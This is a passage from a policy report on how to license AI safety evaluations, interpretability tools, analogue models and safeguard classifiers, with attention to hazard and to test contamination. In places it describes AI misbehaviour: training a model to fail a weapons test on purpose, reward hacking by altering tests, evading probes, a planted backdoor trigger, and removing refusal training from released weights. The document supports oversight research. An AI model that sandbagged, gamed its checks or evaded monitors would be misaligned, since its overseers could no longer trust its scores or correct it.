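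Even a summary may need to leave out some details. SecureBio reported that most of the models answered every question on one of the highest-risk themes, but it did not name the theme. This alerted developers to a common weakness in their safeguards without showing potential attackers where it was.

### Hazard and contamination

Owners keep evaluation questions secret for two reasons. The first is that a question or its answer might help someone cause harm. Advice on why a virus culture keeps dying, for example, could help a terrorist as easily as a vaccine researcher. This risk exists whether or not an AI model is ever exposed to the question.

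The second reason is contamination, which occurs when test questions enter a model's training data. Developers train models on text from the internet, and a model that has seen a question with its answer may repeat the answer without being able to work it out. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 200 questions, a score of 40%. If it has also memorised the answers to 60 others, it will score 70%, and its developer may restrict a model that is less capable than it appears.

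Deliberate training could instead lower the score. Developers want high scores on most tests, but a developer in a hurry to release a model would prefer a low score on a test of weapons knowledge. It could train the model to fail any question the model recognised.

Publishing an evaluation question can endanger people, make the evaluation less informative, or both. *BioTIER* also includes 144 prompts on harmless biology, which models should answer. Publishing them would endanger nobody, but if developers trained on them, the benchmark would no longer show whether a model wrongly refuses other harmless questions. An owner can safely publish harmless questions once it has replaced them, but hazardous questions remain unsafe to publish even after they are replaced.

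### How owners have released their tests

| Tool | Size | Who can get it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench | Three tasks for AI agents | Anyone, apart from one withheld prompt | Its makers judged that the benefits of publishing the rest outweighed the risks |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions | Selected organisations | Hazard and contamination |
| *BioTIER* | 542 prompts | Applicants with a legitimate testing purpose | Hazard and contamination |
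| US government cyber test | Classified | Government agencies | National security |
| Inspect | Software for running tests | Anyone | To give testers a shared set of tools |

ABC-Bench is the most open of the three biology tests, although its published tasks are not trivial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports three laboratory experiments in which scripts from an OpenAI model directed a robot to assemble DNA with the expected sequences. But laboratories assemble DNA every day for good reasons, whereas the withheld prompt concerns how to get past the checks on DNA orders.

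The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot virus experiments. A published answer key would be a troubleshooting guide, so removing a few sensitive items would not make the rest safe. In 2025 the leading model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. Chan and colleagues caution that such scores do not show that a user could complete an experiment. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore state whether the test measured the ability to answer troubleshooting questions or the ability to complete laboratory work.

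The *BioTIER* benchmark has three tiers of prompts: 249 on the most dangerous topics, 149 on research with both good and harmful uses, and 144 that are harmless. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of review. The benchmark measures whether a model answers but doesn't check whether the answer is right, so it tests safeguards more than abilities. The tiers describe what a model should tell different users, but the benchmark's owner could also use them to decide which laboratories may see which prompts.

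SecureBio also withheld some prompts. If a model does much better on the shared prompts than on the withheld ones, its developer has probably trained it on the shared ones. Several AI companies helped fund the benchmark's development, but SecureBio states that funders had no role in choosing the prompts or analysing the results.

A licence to run a test only once would be of limited use, because companies change their safeguards after release. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous prompts in May 2026 and 73.5% in July. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Testers need permission to repeat a test and should date the results they publish.

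SecureBio ran the benchmark on Inspect, evaluation software that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell it. Inspect can send questions to a model and record the answers, but it doesn't include SecureBio's questions. A benchmark's owner can therefore use open software while restricting access to the questions.

The US government's cyber test is much more closed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.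 The questions could then stay classified while someone outside the agency checked the test.

### Bringing the analysis to the data

An owner can also let researchers use hazardous material without giving them a copy. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for data used to train biological AI models. The paper sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what a model could learn from it.

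| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells |
| BDL-2 | How viruses with the potential to cause animal pandemics spread to new hosts, survive outside them or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses more transmissible, more severe, or resistant to immunity and drugs |
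| BDL-4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains |

BDL-0 data would remain unrestricted, and controls would tighten at each level above it. The framework covers newly created data, since restricting files that people have already downloaded would achieve little. Evo 2's developers, for example, left viruses that infect humans out of the model's DNA training data, but other researchers later trained it on 110 of them. According to Chan and colleagues, this gave it a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

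Bloomfield and colleagues based the levels on the assumption that laboratory measurements of how a virus behaves are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, but this may prove wrong. They acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses reproduce. If such models keep improving, BDL-1 data could give a model abilities that the framework associates with higher levels. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, because fast sharing then matters more.

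For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a trusted research environment. The host keeps the data on isolated computers. An approved researcher submits a program, the host runs it on the data, and someone checks the output before it leaves. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers analyse health records this way. They would also stop researchers from taking away the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, since the model might reproduce what it had learned.

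Hosts have not yet shown that these environments can support large AI training runs. Running an evaluation takes far less computing, so the method should suit test questions better than training data. A laboratory could test a new way of prompting models on 398 hidden questions and receive only the refusal rate.

But if the environment sends the questions to a commercial model over the internet, the company that runs the model receives all of them. With an open-weight model, the host could avoid this by running a copy on its own machines. For other models, it would need the company's promise not to keep the questions or train on them. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, could in principle hide the questions from the company and the weights from the tester, but they are still cumbersome for large models.

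### What testers need from developers

A tester with excellent questions can still get a misleading result if the developer restricts access to the model. On ABC-Bench's disguise task, for example, some models refused, which showed that their safeguards worked but not what the models could do without them. To measure that, a tester needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. A black-box tester sends questions and reads the answers. A grey-box tester also sees some internal values, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. If a model gave a wrong answer but had put a 30% probability on the right one,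 a grey-box tester would notice. A white-box tester can examine all the internal computations and retrain the model.

The information given to evaluators can include the training data, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. Their time with a model ranges from no access before release to more than 20 working days. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

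Charnock and colleagues combine the first two parts into three access levels and match these levels to phrases in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
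| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A large improvement in ability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the test result | "More innovative" processes |

The matching is the researchers' own interpretation, so a company could sign the code and still dispute the matching. The researchers also expect the standards to change. But a licence could adopt the levels, for instance by granting a tester AL2 access for 20 working days, and both sides would then know roughly what to prepare.

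Giving testers more access creates risks for the developer. A tester can use the probabilities from a grey-box model to work out details of its size and design, and someone who tests several companies' models might carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs and on-site reading rooms, as other industries do. Those measures take staff time, which a small developer may find harder to spare than OpenAI would.

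### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a new model internally. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators mostly study whether models deceive people or escape control, but their publication terms could also apply to tests of biological or cyber abilities.

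On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-member team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings.

This power mattered in the team's November report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material could have helped other companies develop AI faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

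In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report noted. Deeper access may therefore give evaluators better evidence while leaving the public less able to check their judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

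OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can request publication delays and the removal of confidential information. Apollo and Transluce have described their own terms in some detail.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
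| Access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What OpenAI may ask to remove | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
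| What the evaluator may disclose | How removals affected its conclusions, and any refusal to confirm | Whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, and which access requests it refused |

Apollo's terms come from its announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. If Transluce found a serious problem in an internal model, the committee would learn of it, but the public would not hear about it from Transluce.

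OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but also concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

Another concern is who pays the evaluators. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. A pool of safety tests could collect fees from every developer and pay the evaluators, so that no evaluator would depend on the company it was examining.

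### Terms for each part

The following terms would suit a pool that offered biology and cyber tests.

| Part | Who receives it | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Everyone | Publish it without worked examples of hazardous tasks |
| Low-hazard questions | Approved laboratories, as a download | No training or reposting; the owner publishes them once it has replaced them |
| Hazardous questions and answers | Approved users of a trusted research environment | No copies leave, and the host checks all output |
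| Held-back questions | The host only | The host uses them to detect training on the test |
| General scoring software | Everyone | An open-source licence |
| Automatic marking of hazardous tasks | The host only | Limits on the number of runs |
| Scores | The public | State the date, the model version and the level of access |
| Full answers to hazardous questions | Approved users inside the environment | The host deletes them after an agreed period |
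| The model | The evaluator or host | An agreed access level, enough time, and no training on the questions |

Software that automatically marks hazardous tasks needs more protection than ordinary software because a developer could use it to train a model to perform them. The developer could let the model attempt a task thousands of times and reward the attempts that score well, without ever seeing the correct answer. The host should therefore limit the number of runs and, where possible, return one score for the whole test instead of a mark for each attempt.

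The rules on publication should separate hazardous information from trade secrets. The test owner could have 30 days to request the removal of details that would help someone cause harm, and the developer could have the same period to request the removal of trade secrets. An independent reviewer would settle any dispute. Neither party could block a score because it was embarrassing, and the evaluator could always say that evidence had been removed and whether it mattered. Anthropic's reason for editing METR's report would be hard for the reviewer to judge, because information that speeds up a competitor can be both a trade secret and a safety concern.

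### A small university

Suppose three researchers at a university in Peru want to know whether models that refuse dangerous requests in English also refuse them in Spanish. *BioTIER* tested only English, so the result would be useful. The team has little money and no secure computer room. SecureBio offers the data behind its paper to organisations with a track record in AI safety, and this team has none.

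Under the proposed terms, the team could download Inspect and the 144 harmless prompts and get its translation program working locally. The 398 dangerous prompts would stay in the trusted research environment. The host would run the team's program there, send the translated prompts to five models and release only the refusal rates. Ten attempts at each prompt with each model would produce 19,900 answers. At two cents an answer, the test would cost $398, which the pool could pay from developers' fees.

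The team would still need to read the translations to check that they were accurate. One named researcher could do this on a screen inside the environment, after an identity check and a short training course. The journal's reviewers might need the same access. This would be slower than sending everyone a file, but the university would not have to build a secure computer room.

A model company might close the team's account halfway through the study, because an account that sends hundreds of questions about dangerous pathogens looks like an attacker's. Developers that join the pool should have to recognise the pool's test traffic and leave their normal safeguards on, since the team wants to measure them. The team could test open-weight models without anyone's cooperation.

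### A developer that wants to train on the test

Suppose a developer's model refuses only 40% of the dangerous prompts, and the developer asks for all 398 so that it can train the model to refuse them. The motive is good, but the pool should say no. The model might learn to recognise those particular prompts and still answer similar ones, and its score would then rise without the model becoming safer.

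The pool could offer a separate set of training prompts on the same themes and tell the developer in confidence which themes its model handled worst. SecureBio's usual practice of reporting only summary scores protects the test better, but it gives a developer less help in fixing its model. For a test of refusals, naming the weak themes seems worth the risk, because a developer that trains on a whole theme has to teach its model something more general than a list of prompts.

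The pool should refuse requests to train on the Virology Capabilities Test, because training on the correct answers would make a model better at the work the test is meant to warn about. It should not offer practice questions either. A developer could still hire virologists to write its own questions, and no licence for the test could prevent that.

If a developer secretly trained on the shared refusal prompts, its results on the held-back prompts might reveal it. Suppose its model refused 95% of the 398 shared prompts but only 70% of 100 held-back prompts of similar difficulty. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. The pool could mark the published score as unreliable, ask the developer for an explanation and use only new questions for its next model. With 100 held-back prompts, a gap of five percentage points would be weak evidence, so a developer that trained lightly on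 the shared prompts might go undetected.

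## Licensing interpretability tools

An interpretability tool usually becomes more useful as more people use it, because they find its faults and check each other's results, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation loses value when its questions leak. Companies and universities already publish many interpretability tools for anyone to use, but outside researchers often lack a large, current model to use them on.

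### Who offers what

A researcher studying what happens inside a model needs analysis code, access to the model's internals, and often trained components such as sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind and Anthropic give away components and code. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers experiment on large open-weight models. Goodfire, one of the four assessors that OpenAI chose in November 2026, sells a platform.

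| Provider | What it offers | Licence or terms | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope 2, a set of trained components for Gemma 3 models | CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone use, share and adapt the files if they give credit | Still the current version in August |
| Anthropic | A code library for circuit tracing | Open source | Outside developers are still adding to it |
| NDIF | Remote experiments on large open-weight models | Free for research and teaching, with a US affiliation or collaborator; server code under the MIT licence | In service |
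| Goodfire | Silico, a platform for examining and improving models | A paid contract, with no right to pass on access | Replacing an earlier service, Ember |

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes components for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights). Besides sparse autoencoders, the set includes transcoders, which imitate one of the model's processing steps so that a researcher can follow how some features give rise to others.

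To make these components, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. At $20 per terabyte per month, storage alone would cost $2.2 million a month. Few universities could have made the components themselves, even if they had the code.

Anthropic's library generates attribution graphs, which partly show the steps a model took to reach an answer. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might show features for Texas leading to features for Austin. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) explains that the library works on popular open-weight models. Anthropic developed the method on Claude, whose weights it has not released, so outsiders can apply the method to open-weight models but can't repeat the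 original experiments.

### Remote experiments

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher can experiment on a model that runs on someone else's computers. The researcher writes the experiment with NNsight, a free program that sends the instructions to NDIF. NDIF's server carries them out while the model runs and returns the results the researcher asked for. Many users share one loaded copy of the model. An experiment may take less than a second.

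For example, a researcher could record a model's internal activity as it processes "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher could then give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", insert the recorded activity at one layer, and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, that layer probably carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. An ordinary chat interface doesn't allow this experiment, because users can change only the text.

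NDIF's eligibility rule works like a territory clause. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that anyone anywhere can run NNsight on their own hardware, but that the publicly funded computers are for people with an American affiliation or collaborator. However trustworthy the Peruvian team from the earlier example was, it would need an American partner to use those computers. A pool meant to equip poorer countries would have to pay separately for those countries' computer use.

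*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) suggests extending this kind of access to closed models. A neutral host would run the model, users would promise not to extract its weights, and the host would limit how much they could download. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If each account could download one gigabyte a day, a thief with one account would need 2,000 days to copy the model. Fifty accounts working together would need 40 days, which would still give the host time to notice.

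NDIF hosts only open models, so it has not yet tested these protections on weights that a company wants to keep secret. Download limits also would not stop researchers who examine a model's layers from learning trade secrets about its design.

### Goodfire's terms

Goodfire's first product, Ember, offered hosted access to the internals of open models such as Llama 3.3 70B. McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* describes risk-based conditions on access. Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content and malicious behaviour, and filtered what users sent and received. Safety researchers could apply to study the removed features. An AI pool could likewise give everyone most of a tool and require an application only for the hazardous part.

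The standard contract for Silico mainly protects Goodfire's business. Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* limit customers to internal business purposes and forbid them to resell access or reverse engineer the software. Goodfire can suspend a customer whose use creates a security risk. Customers own the record of their experiments, but they give Goodfire a permanent, irrevocable licence to use that record to train and improve its platform, provided it doesn't identify them or reveal their secrets. The baloxavir manufacturers must likewise share their improvements with Roche.

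A university would need to negotiate some of these terms. It would want written permission to publish and to share its methods with other laboratories. A university studying something hazardous might also object to contributing to a commercial product.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that Goodfire charges businesses $1,000 per user per month for Silico and plans special prices and grants for safety researchers. At the full price, five researchers would pay $60,000 a year. They would also have to upload or connect a model for Silico to work on.

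### The case for open release

Interpretability tools pose little direct danger. A sparse autoencoder contains no instructions for making a weapon and is of little use without the model it was trained on. Google DeepMind's interpretability components are built for Gemma 3, whose weights anyone can already download, so withholding the components would prevent little harm.

Open tools also let other researchers check claims that are easy to get wrong. A feature that seems to represent dishonesty might actually respond to fiction, and another team could discover this by trying different texts. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations wrote a review of circuit tracing and its extensions. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced the review alongside new open components. According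 to Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore such components, the library now also supports transcoders trained at Meta. This work would probably have taken longer if every laboratory had needed permission to adapt the code.

### Overlap with capability research

Research that makes a model easier to understand can also make it more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this general problem "safety-capability entanglement" and see a conflict between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of AI abilities with military or security uses. Goodfire advertises methods for "interpreting and improving models" in *Build AI models the way you write software*.

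Goodfire's work on reward hacking is a good example. A model hacks its reward when it earns a good score in training by cheating, for instance by altering a test instead of fixing the program. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when this happens and describes probes (small detectors that read a model's internals) that catch it in real time. A developer could use the probes to train a more honest model, which might also become a better programmer because it could no longer pass by cheating.

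Interpretability research can also help people weaken a model's safeguards.

These are reasonable grounds for caution, but restricting the software would do little to reduce either risk. The companies that could gain the most capability have their own interpretability teams and can write their own code. A malicious user with a copy of an open-weight model already has something more dangerous than the software. A licence that required every student to apply for permission to use a sparse autoencoder would also slow down the people who publish their findings.

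Outside evaluators should keep private some of the probes they use to check models, as they do with test questions, and the licence for a shared probe should forbid developers from training models against it. If a developer trains a model until a probe stops detecting cheating, the model may have learned to cheat in a way that the probe misses.

### What researchers lack

Most interpretability studies use small models because researchers lack computing power, and the most capable systems remain largely unexplored, according to the conference abstract *NDIF*. In 2024, Bau put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters. A shared service can solve this for open models. In April 2026, the largest model on NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, was Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024.

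However much computing power outsiders have, they can examine a closed model's internals only if the developer lets them. OpenAI has given Goodfire permission for a narrow purpose. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's researchers will use its platform inside OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* suggests that a developer may value this expertise highly.

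Answering some questions also requires the training data. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit that publishes its models' training materials, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples and tested fixes. Researchers who had only the weights could have found the behaviour, but not the examples that caused it.

Most researchers have little access to the internals of frontier models, the most capable ones available. A licence on the analysis software alone would restrict something that is easy to copy and fairly safe, without improving that access. A more useful licence would cover experiments on the model. The developer could license a neutral host, which would grant sublicences to researchers as the Medicines Patent Pool does to manufacturers. Researchers would agree to download limits and a ban on extracting weights. The publication rules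 could be the same as for evaluations.

### Small models as stand-ins

In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also publish a small "analogue" of it, as a way to study frontier models without opening them. All four researchers work at Martian, an AI company.

The analogue would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters as the original, so a trillion-parameter model would need an analogue of 5 to 50 billion. The company would train it on the same data with the same objectives, and then train it to imitate the large model, a process called distillation. The company would publish the weights and training scripts but only a general description of the data, which would not be enough to repeat Goodfire's work with Ai2.

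Upadhyay and colleagues want a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, possibly with limited bans on military or surveillance use. Release would be voluntary in the first year and compulsory after that, and companies that refused would face fines or a temporary ban on new releases.

They estimate that an analogue with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. This is probably too low, because they allow 5,700 hours of chip time for the initial training, based on a recipe for a cheap model, but the analogue is supposed to learn from the same data as the frontier model. If that data comes to 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), training would take about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, at roughly six per parameter per token. A chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second would need 500,000 hours, which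 would cost about $6 million at the hourly price they use. A large company could still afford that, but a small one might not be able to.

### Do findings transfer to larger models?

The proposal depends on whether findings about the analogue also hold for the original. Upadhyay and colleagues rely mainly on two studies of steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that change its behaviour.

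In one study, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, so that a certain input made the model misbehave. They found a steering vector that almost eliminated the bad behaviour. They then used a small network to translate the vector for two larger models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, that had the same kind of trigger. The trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. Oozeer, who led the study, is one of the four people behind the proposal.

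In the other study, Lee and colleagues moved seven steering vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion. The transferred vectors had much the same effect as vectors made for the larger model. The researchers also found that models with 1 to 70 billion parameters arrange their representations of words in similar ways. This is encouraging, but similar word representations don't guarantee similar reasoning in later layers.

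The largest jump in size in a single transfer in either study was eightfold, from 1 billion parameters to 8 billion, while under the proposal the frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analogue. Neither study used an analogue distilled from a frontier model. Such an analogue might resemble the frontier model more closely than two ordinary models resemble each other.

Upadhyay and colleagues see a theoretical reason for optimism in the fact that models seem to develop more similar representations as they grow, and they note that performance improves smoothly with size. But a large model could score slightly better than a small one by using a different method, and a safety researcher would need to know that. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models. For example, an analogue that can't carry out a long plan would reveal little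 about how the original model hides one.

The proposal compares analogues with generic drugs, which companies can make partly because the original manufacturer has to disclose information. But a generic manufacturer usually has to test its product against the original, and no such test exists for analogues. Upadhyay and colleagues leave developing one to future work, although without it a company could publish a poor imitation and still comply.

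### The release delay and other objections

Companies would have to publish the analogue one to three months after deploying the frontier model. The delay would give them time to look for dangerous behaviour and add safeguards. It would also prevent outside research on the analogue from influencing the decision to deploy the frontier model. If a company deployed a model on 1 March, it might publish the analogue on 1 June, and a three-month study would finish in September. The findings could still help with later models. The requirement would not apply to models that a company used only internally.

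The company also could not withdraw an analogue that proved dangerous. The size limit is a percentage, so analogues would grow along with frontier models, and a small model today can do things that only a large one could do a few years ago. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security evaluation before release and let regulators set an absolute size limit, but they don't say what should happen if an analogue fails the evaluation.

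Developers may also fear that rivals will learn from an analogue or that customers will use it instead of the paid product. Upadhyay and colleagues reply that Meta's open Llama models led to more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies without measurably reducing Meta's income from selling access. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so its case is weak evidence about companies that depend on selling model access.

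A pool could test the idea with volunteers before any government made it compulsory. Vetted researchers could receive the analogue first, and open release could follow if they found no serious hazard. They would develop their methods on the analogue and send the most promising experiments to a neutral host that ran the full model. NNsight already lets researchers write an experiment for a small model and run the same code on a large one. The host could provide the missing evidence by recording how often findings transferred to the full model. If most failed to transfer, the pool could stop asking for analogues and spend its money on hosted access.

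## Licensing safety-tuned weights

Meta, Google and OpenAI all give away safeguard models, which flag harmful text or images for another system. They also give away general models trained to refuse dangerous requests. A safeguard model can do little except filter, so wide use of it mostly protects people. A general model can write software and explain chemistry, and everyone who downloads it gets those abilities along with the refusals.

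### Models that flag harmful content

Meta's Llama Guard 4 checks each user message or chatbot answer against a list of hazard categories, 14 by default. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories involved. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it runs on a single graphics chip.

| Family | Current versions | What it checks | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) | Text, or text with images | Llama Community License, with an acceptable use policy |
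| ShieldGemma | ShieldGemma 1 (2, 9 or 27 billion) and ShieldGemma 2 (4 billion) | Text in version 1, images in version 2 | Gemma Terms of Use, with a prohibited use policy |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20b and 120b, released in October 2025 | Text, against rules the user writes | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the licence text and notices. It lists no forbidden purposes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* adds a separate usage policy, which may be hard to enforce against someone who relies on the Apache licence alone.

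Meta's and Google's licences seem stricter than a safety filter needs. *Llama Guard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, states that users must accept the Llama Community License. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that companies based in the EU may not develop products with multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, although they may use products that others have built with them. Llama Guard 4 is multimodal, so a German start-up may have no right to use it to filter its own chatbot. A drug licence can restrict sales to certain countries to protect the company's prices, but a free filter has no price to protect and seems unlikely to harm anyone in Germany.

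Google places more restrictions on its safety filter, ShieldGemma, than on its newest general models, which are more capable. It released those models under Apache 2.0 in April 2026, according to *Gemma 4* (2026), but kept the older terms for ShieldGemma. Users have to accept a licence before they download ShieldGemma, but "requests are processed immediately", according to Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card*, so nobody checks who they are.

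OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to work with any written policy. The user supplies the policy and the text to check, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the rules. A gaming forum, for example, could ban discussion of cheating and revise the rule the next day without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that both sizes of the model beat the company's much larger gpt-5-thinking on an internal test, which counted an answer as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under several policies at once. On ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries, both did slightly worse than gpt-5-thinking.

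OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and costly to check everything on a large platform. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its reasoning filter examines. A forum with a million posts a day could do the same. If a small classifier picked out 2% of posts, the larger model would have to read only 20,000 a day.

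Open release has clear advantages for such tools. Suppose a Kenyan charity runs a mental-health chatbot and wants to detect messages about self-harm in Swahili. Meta optimised Llama Guard 4 for English, so the charity would need to test and probably adapt it. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* describes both versions of ShieldGemma as models that users can fine-tune, or train further for their own purposes. The charity could download a filter and fine-tune it on its own computers, without sending anyone's messages abroad. The technology chief of ROOST, a non-profit that helped test OpenAI's filter, argues that organisations deserve to "freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies".

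A company that uses gpt-oss-safeguard can keep its written policy secret, which makes it harder for attackers to test wordings in private because they have the model but not the rules. It could also add a second, unpublished filter. An attacker who gets past a filter still has to get a harmful answer from the model behind it, whereas someone who has a capable general model needs no further help from its owner.

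### General models trained to refuse

Refusal training works well when people use a model as its developer supplied it. SAGEA, which builds models for South Asian languages, tested the largest version of its Celer 2.6 on several categories of prohibited requests. *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (Jha, Paudel et al., 2026) reports that the model refused 99.8% of requests for help with chemical or biological weapons and 99.1% of requests for malicious software. A developer that hosts a model can keep those refusals in place, but if it releases the weights, anyone who holds them can undo the safety training.

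The value of withholding a general model depends on what else people can download. Gemma 4 is already public, and in August 2026 Meta released an open model called Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Requiring a licence for a model weaker than those already public would inconvenience honest users and barely slow down malicious ones. Releasing a model more capable than anything public could give malicious users new abilities, however well the developer had trained it to refuse.

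Some safeguard models are fine-tuned general models. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss, which it had already released under the same licence, so the filter gave downloaders few new abilities. If a company built a filter from its best unreleased model, publishing the filter might give away much of that model. The owner should therefore check what a filter can do after retraining before deciding that open release is safe.

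Owners do not always base such decisions on risk. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Fully open-source tools made up 61.5% of those it classified as potentially dangerous. It found no correlation between how useful a tool was for misuse and how easy it was to obtain.

### Why a model is harder to control than a medicine

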